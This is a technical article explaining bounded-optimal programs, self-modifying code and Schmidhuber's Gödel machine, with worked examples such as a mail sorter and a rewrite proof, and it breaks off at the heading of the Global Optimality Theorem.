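# Self-modifying programs, Gödel machines and bounded optimality

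## What are a bounded-optimal program and a self-modifying program?

A bounded-optimal program is the best program that a given computer can run for a given task, judged by a score that already reflects the time and memory the program uses. A self-modifying program changes its own instructions while it runs. The first idea comes from the theory of rational agents, and the second from the way computers store their programs. Both are relevant to a practical problem, which is that a machine often has to act before it has finished computing what to do. Its designer can choose a good program beforehand or install a rougher one that improves itself as it runs.

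In this theory, an agent is anything that receives inputs from its surroundings (percepts) and produces actions. Utility is a number that measures how well things turned out, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

### Four notions of rationality

Classical decision theory counts an agent as perfectly rational if, at every instant, it takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed so far. The agent need not be omniscient, so it can make a sensible bet and lose. But no computer can always produce the best action instantly, because finding it takes computation, and the world keeps changing while the computation runs. Russell and Subramanian concluded in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, and they compared three weaker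 standards that a machine might meet.

A program is calculatively rational if it eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started computing. A chess program that follows every line of play to the end of the game meets this standard, though it may take 10^50 times too long to choose the right move. Much early AI research aimed at programs of this kind and then tried to speed them up. Russell and Subramanian suspected, but admitted they could not prove, that such programs are a poor starting point for systems that must act within a time limit.

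Metalevel rationality takes into account the resources that computing uses. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good described it as "type II" rationality, in which the agent carries out, for each decision, the best available combination of a computation and the action that results from it. In chess with a time limit for each move, such an agent would examine only the positions that lead it to the best move it can find in time. But selecting those positions is itself a computation, often a harder one than choosing the move, and Good's standard leaves out the time it takes. Engineers use rough versions of the standard, such as a policy that limits how far ahead a chess program looks, but nothing guarantees that the rough version is the best one.

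A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has higher expected utility over the situations the machine will meet. All computation time affects this score, including time spent choosing what to compute, because a program that takes too long to choose acts late and scores lower. A bounded-optimal program may still play bad moves and contain ugly shortcuts. Russell and Subramanian argue for this standard on the grounds that designers control programs directly and actions only through programs.

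Bounded optimality can be confused with "bounded rationality", a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. Simon wanted economists to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes that the term now covers a wide range of descriptive and prescriptive accounts. Simon's work dealt mostly with "satisficing", which means searching until some option is good enough. Bounded optimality is narrower and stricter, because it requires an exact maximum over a defined set of programs.

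Choosing programs instead of actions can change the solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a known, fixed number of rounds and have no limit on computation, defection is the only equilibrium strategy. Neyman showed in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are finite automata, which are simple machines with a limited number of internal states, and that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian interpret this as a bounded-optimality result in which memory is limited instead of speed.

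### The formal definition

At each time step 0, 1, 2, ..., the agent receives a percept and produces an action, which may be the null action of doing nothing. The *agent function* f assigns an action to every possible history of percepts, as a lookup table would. It specifies what the agent does at each step but not how the agent chooses that action.

The environment E consists of a set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a rule that determines what the agent perceives of each state.

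The *architecture* M is the machine, and L_M is the finite set of all programs it can run. An *agent program* l in L_M has an *internal state*, roughly the contents of its working memory. At each time step, M takes the program, its current internal state and the latest percept, and produces a new internal state and an action. M can execute only a limited number of instructions per step. If the program has not reached a result by the end of a step, the action is null or repeats the previous one, so the agent's action may be a response to a percept from many steps earlier.

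Running l on M produces an agent function, Agent(l, M). Many agent functions cannot arise in this way on a given machine. Those that can are the *feasible* ones:

Feasible(M) = all f such that f = Agent(l, M) for some program l in L_M

Feasibility is a much stricter condition than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually outputs the right value, and feasible on M if some program on M outputs it at the right time. For example, the exhaustive chess program computes an optimal move for any position, but under tournament rules its agent function outputs no move before time runs out, so it loses.

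The utility function U assigns a number to the complete history of the environment's states. It belongs to the problem that the designer wants to solve, and the program need not contain any representation of it. The value of a program is then the utility of the history that unfolds when the program runs:

V(l, M, E) = U(the history that results when l runs on M in E)

When the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, E stands for a set of environments with probabilities attached, and V becomes the average over that set.

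Perfect rationality and bounded optimality now differ in one place. Write "argmax" for the item at which a quantity is highest:

Perfectly rational agent function: f_opt = argmax of V(f, E) over all agent functions f

Bounded-optimal program: l_opt = argmax of V(l, M, E) over all programs l in L_M

The first maximum is taken over every conceivable agent function, and M usually cannot produce the best one. The second is taken over the finite set of programs that M can run, so at least one program always attains it. Russell and Subramanian give the example of tournament chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. Eight megabytes is 2^26 bits, which allows 2^(2^26) different programs, a number about twenty million digits long. Far fewer of them play legal chess. One or more of those have the best expected result against a given population of grandmasters, and any program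 that does is bounded-optimal.

The definition guarantees that such a program exists. It gives no method for finding it, and Russell and Subramanian remarked drily that they were not yet ready to announce which program it was. Its identity also depends on everything in the formula: a slower processor, a different time limit or a weaker set of opponents can each put a different program on top. (A looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, forgives a constant factor in the speed or size of the machine.)

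### Three rules and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian's working example is a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Its program is a sequence of decision procedures, or rules. Each rule takes a fixed time to run and has a quality, which is the expected utility of acting on its output immediately. The machine runs the rules in order. When the deadline arrives or the sequence ends, it takes the action from the highest-quality rule it has completed. If it has completed none, it scores zero.

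Suppose rule 1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, rule 2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and rule 3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The table gives the value of every program that runs rules from this set in increasing order of quality, under three kinds of time pressure.

| Program | Deadline at exactly 6 seconds | No deadline, each second costs 0.05 | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds |
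|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Rule 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Rules 1, 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Rules 1, 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Rules 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Rules 1, 2, 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |

With a fixed deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. For a deadline of 6 seconds, that is rule 2. Rule 3 is best if the deadline is 7 seconds or later, and rule 1 is best if it is between 2 and 5 seconds. With the 6-second deadline, running rule 1 before rule 2 makes the result worse, because rule 2 then finishes at 7 seconds and the machine has to act on rule 1's output.

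When each second of running time carries a fixed penalty c, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality minus c times its running time. These three rules happen to gain exactly 0.1 of quality per second, so rule 3, which runs longest, is best whenever c is below 0.1. At 0.1, all three score zero. Above 0.1, all three score below zero, and rule 1 is best because it runs for the shortest time.

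The random deadline takes a little more work. Assume that a signal announces the deadline when it comes, so that the machine can act on whatever it has. Take rules 1 and 2 in sequence. Rule 1 finishes at second 2 and rule 2 at second 7. The chance that the deadline falls between those two moments is 0.5, and the machine then gets 0.2. The chance that it falls after second 7 is 0.3, and then the machine gets 0.5. In the remaining cases it gets nothing:

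V = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

Adding rule 3 at the end doesn't change the score, because rule 3 would finish at second 14, after any possible deadline. Rule 2 alone also scores 0.25, because it finishes at second 5 and the deadline comes later than that half the time. So several programs tie for first place, as often happens, and all of them are bounded-optimal.

The tie depends on the particular numbers used. If the quality of rule 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the sequence of rules 1 and 2 scores 0.30, while rule 2 alone still scores 0.25 and no other single rule scores higher. Running the quick, crude rule first now helps because it provides an answer if the deadline comes early. Russell and Subramanian found the same effect in a simulated mail sorter that could choose among 40 neural networks, of which the slower ones were more accurate. When letters arrived at random, about six a minute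 on average, the best sequence of networks did roughly 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

V does not count the time spent searching for the best sequence. The designer does this search before the machine starts, and standard optimisation methods make it quick for small problems like this one. A program could also do some of the searching while it runs, but that would leave it less time for the task.

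### Programs that change their own code

An ordinary computer stores a program's instructions in memory as bits, just as it stores data. An instruction that writes to memory can therefore overwrite another instruction, and the processor executes the new one the next time it reaches that address. Operating systems usually prevent this, but they allow exceptions, including some for changes to their own code.

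The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, routinely modifies its own code. Suppose some kernel code should print a message only when an option is on, and the option is nearly always off. The obvious program tests the option on every pass. The kernel documentation's *Static Keys* describes another way. The kernel contains, at that point, an instruction that does nothing, five bytes long on the x86 processors common in PCs. When somebody turns the option on, the kernel overwrites those five bytes with a jump to the code that prints the message. The rewrite is slow, but choosing the branch afterwards takes almost no time. If a rewrite takes R units of time and saves s units on every later pass, it makes up for the time it took after R/s passes. It therefore saves time overall for an option that people rarely switch, on a path that the processor takes millions of times.

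The patch makes the kernel faster at something it already did. Other rewrites can change more than that. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorted rewrites by how far they go. The lowest level covers changes that only disguise a program, such as those a computer virus makes to escape detection. Yampolskiy calls only these "self-modification", though most computer scientists use the term more widely. The next level is self-improvement, in which a program tunes itself to its users or surroundings but keeps the same basic method. The top level is recursive self-improvement, in which each version is also better at producing the next.

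Gains at the middle level tend to run out. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more no improvements would be left. The figures are invented, but the reasoning is sound enough. The compiler has a fixed set of optimisations, and running faster does not add to them.

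### Proof, consistency and soundness

A program that can overwrite its own instructions can also break itself. One safeguard is to require a proof that each rewrite will help before the program makes it. "Proof" here has its exact meaning in logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains. A *formal system* is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. A mechanical procedure must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A *proof* is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A *theorem* is any statement that has a proof. The system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if all its theorems are true. A sound system is always consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be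 true, but a consistent system can be unsound.

Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, provides an example. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Nearly all mathematicians hold that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If they are right, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent." A contradiction in the enlarged system would let Peano arithmetic refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The enlarged system is therefore consistent but unsound, and it can mislead a machine. It proves, for instance, that a program will halt if it checks the proofs of Peano arithmetic one after another and stops only at a contradiction. The program will never halt, so a machine that relied on the theorem and waited for the result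 would wait forever.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) introduced the Gödel machine, a program that contains a formal description of its own code, its hardware and its utility function. The program searches for a proof that some rewrite of its code would bring more utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds such a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof search.

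Comparing this design with the definition of l_opt raises two questions. The first is whether a bounded-optimal program can rewrite itself and still be bounded-optimal. Such a program already does at least as well as every other program on its machine, so it is unclear what it could gain from a rewrite. The second is whether a Gödel machine ends up better or worse than the program a designer would have installed at the start, since the Gödel machine uses some of its own running time to search, while the designer searches in advance.

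## May a bounded-optimal program rewrite itself?

A bounded-optimal program may rewrite itself if its machine allows it. "Bounded-optimal" describes the program that the designer installs, and the score V covers everything that happens afterwards, including any changes the program makes to its own code. So the best program to install can be one that replaces half of its instructions in the first minute.

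Read literally, Russell and Subramanian's definitions don't allow a bounded-optimal program to rewrite itself. Their architecture is a fixed interpreter that runs whatever program it is given. At every time step it returns a new internal state and an action but never a new program, so the program l stays the same for the agent's whole life.

This matters less than it seems to, because the internal state can contain code. Suppose l is a short loop that repeatedly fetches the next instruction from the internal state and executes it. The agent then rewrites itself whenever it changes the instructions stored there. The initial internal state depends on l, so a designer who chooses l also chooses the instructions that the loop runs first. An ordinary computer works in much this way, with the processor as the fixed interpreter and the contents of memory, both code and data, as the internal state.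 For such a machine, L_M is in effect the set of all possible initial memory contents, so the candidates for l_opt already include programs that later overwrite parts of themselves.

A bounded-optimal program may rewrite itself, even though it already does at least as well as every other program. That comparison scores each starting program together with all the rewrites it will go on to make, so the best program's score already includes the effect of its own rewrites.

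Could there be a profitable rewrite that the best program fails to make? Suppose that after some history of percepts h, a bounded-optimal program l would do better on average by switching to different code, even counting the cost of the switch, and that l does not switch. Now take a second program that behaves exactly like l except that it switches after h:

V(second program) − V(l) = P(h) × (average gain from switching after h)

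If h has any chance of occurring, the difference is positive, and l was not bounded-optimal. But this argument assumes that the second program fits on M. That program needs extra instructions to recognise h and make the switch, and l may have been using that memory and time for something else. So a bounded-optimal program can omit a rewrite that looks beneficial on its own, because making room for the extra instructions would reduce performance more than the rewrite would improve it.

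### When rewriting raises the maximum

Let F be the set of programs on M that never change their own code, and let S be the set of all programs on M. Every member of F is also a member of S, so

max of V over S ≥ max of V over F

The designer can still choose the best fixed program when the machine permits rewriting, provided that M itself stays the same. A computer that has to check for altered instructions before executing them might run every program more slowly, which would make it a different machine with a different maximum. The inequality also compares only the best programs in S and F. S contains more bad programs than F, including ones that ruin themselves, and is harder to search.

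The maximum rises when some rewriting program does something useful that no fixed program on the same machine can do in time. The simplest cases involve memory. For example, a mail sorter might have 100 words of memory, each holding one instruction or one table entry. A start-up routine takes 50 words and runs once, and the sorting routine takes 20. The remaining words hold a table that matches addresses to bins, and each entry covers 0.5% of the mail. Letters whose addresses are not in the table go to a reject bin and earn nothing.

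If the program keeps its start-up routine, the table has 100 − 50 − 20 = 30 words and covers 15% of the mail. If the program overwrites the routine after running it, the table grows to 80 words and covers 40%.

The extra 50 entries cannot be in memory at the start, because the start-up routine occupies their space. The program has to read them in from outside, which takes space and time. If the loading instructions take up w words and stay in memory, the table covers (80 − w)/2 per cent of the mail, which is 35% for a 10-word loader. A 50-word loader would fill all the space freed by the start-up routine, leaving no gain.

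For now, we ignore the loader's size and suppose that the machine misses the first d letters of a run of N while it loads. The rewriting program sorts 0.40 × (N − d) letters and the fixed program sorts 0.15 × N, so the rewriting program sorts more if N is greater than 1.6d. With a delay of 100 letters, that means any run longer than 160 letters. In a run of 1,000 letters, the rewriting program sorts 360 and the fixed one sorts 150.

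The start-up routine might also be needed again. Suppose the power fails once during the run and the memory keeps its contents. The fixed program restarts and carries on, but the program that overwrote its start-up routine sorts nothing more. Leaving loading aside, if the failure comes halfway through, the rewriting program has sorted 20% of the run's mail, which is still more than the fixed program's 15%. If the failure comes before three-eighths of the way through, the fixed program does better. Which program is better therefore depends on when and how often the power fails, which nobody can work out from the code.

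### What stored-program machines gain

The sorter gains so much from rewriting itself because its memory is tiny, and rewriting adds much less when memory is unlimited. Reiter noted in *On Self-Modifying Programs* (1972) that no form of self-modification enlarges the set of functions a computer can compute. An ordinary program can always imitate a self-modifying one by storing the changeable instructions as data and interpreting them.

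Reiter also studied flowcharts in which some instructions replace others, and proved that an ordinary flowchart can do the same work as long as the number of instructions stays fixed. The changeable instructions then have only finitely many combinations of versions. The ordinary flowchart has a separate copy of each instruction for each combination in which the program can reach it, and every rewrite becomes a jump from one set of copies to another. Ten changeable instructions with two versions each have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, so in the worst case the ordinary flowchart is about a thousand times as large. A program can instead keep one copy of everything and a set of switches that record which version is current, which saves space but requires testing the switches as the program runs. Reiter could ignore the extra space and time because the question was only whether an equivalent flowchart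 exists, but V includes both.

Reiter's equivalence fails if a program can grow without limit. In one example, the program adds a copy of an instruction A to itself each time a test succeeds. When the test fails, the program runs all the copies and halts, so it performs A exactly one more time than the test succeeded. An ordinary flowchart program of fixed size can do the same only if it has a counter.

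Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, compared the speeds of two idealised computers with unlimited memory. One has a fixed program, separate from its data. The other stores its program as numbers in the same registers as its data, using one register for each instruction's operation and another for the address or constant it uses. On both machines, an instruction takes longer if it handles longer numbers. Cook and Reckhow proved that the machines' speeds differ by at most a constant factor. A fixed program can simulate a stored one by holding it in an array, looking up each instruction and carrying it out. A stored program can simulate a fixed one using at most six instructions for each of the fixed program's.

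That second imitation depends on self-modification. A program sometimes has to store a number in a register whose address it has just computed. The fixed-program machine has a special instruction for this, called indirect addressing. The stored-program machine in the comparison lacks one, so its program rewrites itself instead. It computes the address, writes it into the second half of a later "store" instruction, and then executes that instruction. Without this rewriting, a program could reach only the registers whose addresses its author had written into it. Giving the machine indirect addressing would speed it up by no more than a constant factor.

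Constant factors don't affect asymptotic bounded optimality, so a designer who aims only for that standard loses little by forbidding rewrites, at least while memory is plentiful. They can matter for strict bounded optimality. In the earlier zip-code example, the rule with quality 0.7 took 7 seconds and missed the 6-second deadline, so it scored 0. A rewrite that cut its running time by a sixth would let it finish in about 5.8 seconds and score 0.7.

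For some problems, the fastest program must modify itself. It has been known since 1971 that, on stored-program machines, there are arbitrarily complex functions with optimal programs whose running time no other program can improve by any constant factor, and that all of these optimal programs modify themselves. *k versus k+1 Index Registers and Modifiable versus Non-modifiable Programs* (Mehlhorn, Paul and Uhrig, 1992) quantifies the gap between self-modifying and fixed programs for the very simple task of copying a block of N words to k other places in memory.

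Every word requires one load and k stores, so every program takes at least k + 1 steps per word. The program receives the addresses of the blocks only when it starts. It can track its place in a block with an index register, a fast register that holds a position in memory. But there are k + 1 blocks, counting the original, and only k index registers, so a fixed program must repeatedly take extra steps.

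A self-modifying program avoids this. It reads the k + 1 addresses once and writes them as constants into a new sequence of load and store instructions. After that it needs only a single index register, to count along all the blocks together. It writes c copies of the sequence one after another, so that it has to check for the end of the block only once every c words. Once the blocks and the memory are large enough, the costs per word are:

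Self-modifying program: k + 1 + 3/c steps, plus a one-off cost for writing the new code

Fixed program: at least k + 1 + 1/(8r²) steps, where r is the number of registers in the processor

With one copy to make, four registers and c = 1,000, this comes to 2.003 steps per word, against at least 2.0078 for a fixed program. The proven saving is about a quarter of one per cent. The real saving may be larger, because Mehlhorn and colleagues proved only that the penalty is at least 1/(8r²). They also showed that a fixed program with one more index register needs only k + 1 + 2/c steps per word, so in this case, too, rewriting makes up for missing hardware.

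They called their result quite weak. The proof works only if loading a word changes very little in the processor. They left the question open for processors in which a load can combine the new word with everything the registers already hold.

### Learning on a small machine

The programs in Russell and Subramanian's own theorem about learning do not change while they run. A separate procedure practises on sample episodes, such as letters to be sorted, finds a good rule for each running time and estimates its quality. The designer then puts the rules in the order that looks best on those estimates. With high probability, the finished program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by no more than

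ε + 2e

where ε is the most by which a learned rule falls short of the best rule with the same running time, and e is the largest error in the estimates of quality. The error e counts twice because it can make the chosen sequence look better than it is and also make a better sequence look worse. If ε is 0.02 and e is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04.

In their closing pages, they considered an agent that has to learn while it works. They suggested that if its program is too small, there may be no configuration that stays best for long. The agent would have to adapt to a shorter horizon and "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete". They offered this as a direction for future research and proved nothing about it.

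A small program cannot hold rules for every condition the agent will meet, as a large one can. Suppose the mail changes with the seasons, each season needs its own 60-word recognition routine, and the machine has 80 words of memory free. The four routines would take 240 words, so a fixed program has room for only one, which suits a quarter of the year. A program that uses the other 20 words for learning could replace the routine each season, reusing the same 60 words.

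This machine still has a bounded-optimal program, which is the starting program that does best over the whole year, even though the code in memory changes from one season to the next. Finding it is much harder than in the earlier examples because its score depends on how well it learns. What the agent learns may also affect the situations it meets later, and Russell and Subramanian remarked that little was known about learning in such cases.

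### An agent that outputs its own successor

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), thought it reasonable to assume that bounded optimality covers self-modifying programs, although the original definition does not state this. They then defined a version that makes rewriting explicit.

At each time step the current program π receives the latest observation and outputs an action a and the program π′ that will run at the next step. It has to finish within a fixed number of computation steps and a fixed number of bits of memory, which must hold both its code and its working memory. If it does not, the machine uses default values. The successor π′ may be identical to π or differ only slightly, for instance by having the latest observation written into it. Because each program receives only the latest observation, anything the agent needs to remember must be in the code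 it passes on.

The same computer can be described in Russell and Subramanian's framework, where the program is constant and all change takes place in the internal state, or in Orseau and Ring's, where there is no separate internal state and all change takes place in the program.

The value of a program π after a history h of actions and observations is

V(π, h) = Σ over (a, π′) of π(a, π′ | latest observation) × Σ over o of ρ(o | h, a) × [γ × u(h′) + V(π′, h′)]

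The sign Σ means "add up over all the possibilities". The first factor is the probability that π outputs the action a and the successor π′, since a program may make random choices. Next, ρ is the probability that the surroundings respond with the observation o. The history h′ is h with a and o added to it. The utility u of that history lies between 0 and 1. The weight γ determines how much the current step counts, and the weights for all steps add up to 1. The last term is the value of the successor from the next step on, which the same formula gives. The optimal agent is

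π* = argmax of V(π, empty history) over all programs π within the limits of time and memory

The mail sorter fits this scheme. Suppose that a run lasts T steps of equal weight, that utility at each step is the share of mail the sorter handles, and that loading the larger table takes one step. A program that always passes on an unchanged copy of itself has a value of 0.15. A program that spends the first step loading the table has zero utility at that step, and its successor has a utility of 0.40 at each remaining step, so the original program's value is 0.40 × (T − 1)/T. That is 0 for a run of one step, 0.20 for two steps and 0.36 for ten. Of these two programs, the one that rewrites itself is therefore optimal for any run of two or more steps.

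The formula contains only one maximisation, over the program that runs first. All later programs are outputs of earlier ones. Good successors raise the value of π* as good actions do, through the terms of the sum. The environment responds to the agent's actions but has no access to its code, an assumption that Orseau and Ring later drop.

For ρ they prefer a weighted mixture of all computable environments, because nobody knows for certain what the true environment is. No program can calculate this mixture exactly, so their definition is uncomputable, as they point out. The solution is still a computable agent, because it is the best of the finitely many programs that fit within the memory limit.

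### Optimality without proof

A bounded-optimal program does not have to establish that its rewrites are good. It need not represent the designer's utility function or, as Orseau and Ring add, the weights γ. The sorter in the example above finishes its start-up routine and then writes table entries over it. Nothing in its 100 words represents the share of mail it will handle or compares that share with the alternative. Whether it is bounded-optimal depends on how it performs on this machine with this mail, even if nobody ever finds out.

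A bounded-optimal program already has the highest expected score possible on its machine, so that score cannot rise if the program is altered to search for a proof that a rewrite will help before making it. The altered program makes the same rewrite as the original, but later, if it finds a proof, and goes without the rewrite if it doesn't.

On other machines and tasks, the bounded-optimal program may itself contain a proof searcher. If the useful rewrites depend on facts that emerge only while the program runs, reasoning about them may be the best use of some of its time. Whether the program contains a proof searcher depends on M and E, and a sorter with 100 words of memory, for example, has little room for one.

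A program that rewrites itself without justifying the changes gives its designer no evidence that they are good. Even the best program makes rewrites that turn out badly in some environments, as the sorter does when the power fails early, so a single outcome, good or bad, doesn't show whether the designer chose the right program. To know that a program is bounded-optimal, the designer has to compare it with every other program the machine could run, over all the situations the machine might face. That was feasible for three sorting rules and a deadline, but there is no general way to do it for Orseau and Ring's agent. A designer who cannot finish the comparison in advance might leave part of it to the program, and let the program change its code only when it has proved that the change is worth making.

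## How does a Gödel machine decide to rewrite itself?

A Gödel machine rewrites itself when it has proved that switching to particular new code at a particular moment will bring more utility than continuing unchanged. Schmidhuber published the final version of the design in 2006. From the start, the computer runs two programs side by side. An ordinary problem solver deals with the environment and may be poor at it, while a proof searcher looks for proofs about the whole machine, including the proof searcher. Unlike a bounded-optimal program, a Gödel machine has to contain its utility function, because its proofs are about utility.

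### The machine and its axioms

The machine's life consists of time steps 1, 2, ..., T, where T may be unknown. Its state s is the entire contents of its memory, treated as one long string of bits. Some stretches of the string have names: *time* holds the clock, *x* the latest input, *y* the latest output and *p* the software. At step 1, p consists of the solver, e(1), and the proof searcher. Env stands for the state of the environment. The usual utility function is the expected total of the rewards still to come:

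u(s, Env) = E[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + ... + r(T) ], given s and Env

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the average over the environment's possible responses. This function accounts for the time spent on proof search, because the solver earns no reward during steps given to the searcher. The designer may choose a different function, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average, as long as it can be written in the machine's formal language.

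The initial software also contains a formal system, A, with six kinds of axiom. The examples in the table are Schmidhuber's.

| Kind of axiom | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the memory changes from one step to the next | Unless a certain bit signals a jump, the number that marks the current instruction goes up by 1 |
| Reward | What instructions and actions cost, and which inputs count as reward | Whenever two particular input bits are both 1, the total reward rises by 3 |
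| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | The environment follows some unknown probability distribution from a given set |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of bit strings | The standard textbook axioms |
| Initial state | The contents of the memory at step 1 | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The formula for u above |

The searcher can use the hardware and initial-state axioms to deduce what a program in memory will do without running it. The uncertainty axioms also let it derive probabilities for events that aren't certain. For example, it might prove that if certain bits now have certain values, the probability that a particular input will arrive within 15,597 steps is above 0.998.

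The environment axioms are the hardest to get right, because the designer knows the hardware better than the environment. They can be very weak, assuming only that inputs follow some computable probability distribution, or strong enough to make every input predictable. Stronger axioms let the machine prove more but are more likely to be false.

### How a program can contain its own description

The initial-state axioms describe the software, and they are part of the software. This looks circular, because a complete description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. Schmidhuber's answer is brief: a piece of software can include a program that prints the whole of that software. An English sentence can do the same trick:

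Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints the whole instruction. The part in quotation marks describes only the part before it, and the quotation needs no description because it can simply be copied.

A program can work in the same way. It contains a coded copy of all its other parts and a short routine that outputs this copy once as instructions and once as data. Together, the two outputs reproduce the whole program, including the coded copy. So when the searcher needs an axiom about bits 7 to 9 at step 1, the software reconstructs those bits and supplies their values. This avoids storing a separate axiom for each bit, which would take far more room than the program itself.

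### The six instructions

The searcher does not write proofs directly. It runs one small program after another, each of which is a proof technique that tries to build a proof. (The order in which it tries them determines how long the search takes, which is a large subject in itself.) A technique can read any part of the memory but can write to very little of it. The memory map in Schmidhuber (2009), *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, a later account of the same design, marks off a scratch area, a space called *switchprog* for the candidate code, and a space called *proof*. To work on a proof, the technique has to use six special instructions:

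- get-axiom(n) adds the nth axiom to the proof.
- apply-rule(k, m, n) applies the kth rule of inference to the mth and nth theorems in the proof and adds the result. If the rule does not fit those theorems, the machine stops the technique.
- delete-theorem(m) removes a theorem to free memory, after which the technique can no longer use it.
- set-switchprog(m, n) copies bits m to n of the scratch area into switchprog.
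- state2theorem(m, n) reads bits m to n of the machine's memory and adds their values to the proof as a theorem.
- check() tests whether the last theorem justifies a rewrite and, if it does, starts the rewrite.

No other instruction can add a line to the proof, so every line is an axiom, an observation or a valid inference from earlier lines. A proof technique made of random instructions will probably achieve nothing, but it cannot produce an invalid proof, so the machine needs no separate program to check its reasoning.

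The instruction state2theorem lets the machine add a theorem by observing part of its own state, which formal systems do not normally allow. The machine can therefore use what it learns from its inputs, and it can run a program when that is the quickest way to find out what the program outputs. Each observation carries a time label. In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls the instruction at step 7,770,000 and gets the theorem that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555, because the preliminary checks and reading the clock took 5,555 steps. Some parts of the memory, including the variables that the reading routine uses, change while the machine is reading them. The instruction tests for this first and adds no theorem if the reading would be unreliable.

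### The target theorem

A target theorem compares two futures that differ, at the start, in a single bit. This *switch bit* is 0 when the machine begins its life, and only check() can set it to 1. If it is 1 at step t1, the machine goes on to run the code in switchprog. If it is 0, the existing software carries on, and so does its search for other rewrites. The theorem has the form

u(s(t1) with switch bit = 1, Env(t1)) > u(s(t1) with switch bit = 0, Env(t1))

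The switch bit can have only one value at t1, so one side of the inequality always concerns something that will not happen. We get the two sides by setting the switch bit to 1 for one and 0 for the other in the state s at t1, leaving everything else unchanged. The candidate code needs no separate mention because it is part of s.

The target theorem includes a time label, t1, because proving and switching both take time. A proof that the machine should switch at step 1,000 is useless if the machine finishes it at step 5,000. The proof technique therefore has to choose a future time and prove the theorem for it. When check() finds a target theorem at the end of the proof, it tests whether it can still set the switch bit before the clock reaches t1. If it can't, it returns without switching. If it can, it sets the bit to 1, reads the clock repeatedly until t1 has passed, and hands control to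 switchprog.

The proof does not have to calculate either utility. It only has to establish which is higher.

### One rewrite from start to finish

Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that makes one subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast, and remarks that installing it would take negligible time compared with the machine's lifetime. The paper gives no figures for this case, but suppose the machine runs for 10^12 steps, split equally between the solver and the searcher. The subroutine takes up 10% of all steps, so doubling its speed frees 5% of all steps. The rewrite gives these to the solver, which earns one unit of reward for every million steps it runs. Installing the new code takes 10,000 steps.

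1. A proof technique writes the new subroutine into the scratch area, together with the code that will install it. It uses set-switchprog to copy both into switchprog.
2. Using get-axiom, it brings in the initial-state axioms that describe the old subroutine and the hardware and reward axioms that give the effect and the cost of each instruction. Using apply-rule, it derives that the new version produces the same results in half the steps, and eventually it derives the target theorem for t1 = 1,000,000,000.
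3. At step 999,900,000 it calls check(), which takes a few thousand steps to recognise the theorem. There is time to spare, so check() sets the switch bit to 1 and waits.
4. Just after step 1,000,000,000, switchprog starts. It overwrites the old subroutine, sets the switch bit back to 0 and returns control to the main software. The searcher resumes where it left off.

If the machine makes no other rewrites, the solver gets about 50 billion extra steps over the rest of the machine's lifetime and earns about 50,000 extra units. Installing the rewrite loses at most 0.01 of a unit. The rewrite makes up for this loss after 10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000 steps, so if the machine's axioms are true, it could not prove the theorem with fewer steps than that left.

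The theorem holds only if the solver can use the steps freed by the faster searcher to earn more reward. If the solver had already collected every available reward, the two sides would be equal and the strict inequality would fail. The right-hand side must also include whatever the unmodified machine would do later, such as finding the same patch again. In this example, installing the patch immediately is still better, because a machine that waits keeps running the slower searcher in the meantime.

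Some other rewrites should be much easier to prove useful. Schmidhuber imagines a solver that starts with a long set-up phase in an environment that rewards pressing a lever. The solver needs only a short proof that it is better to stop setting up and press the lever. In another case, it is 8 p.m., an agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should leave now, and it can settle the details on the way. If an environment rewards only repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine may even delete its proof searcher.

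### The Global Optimality Theorem

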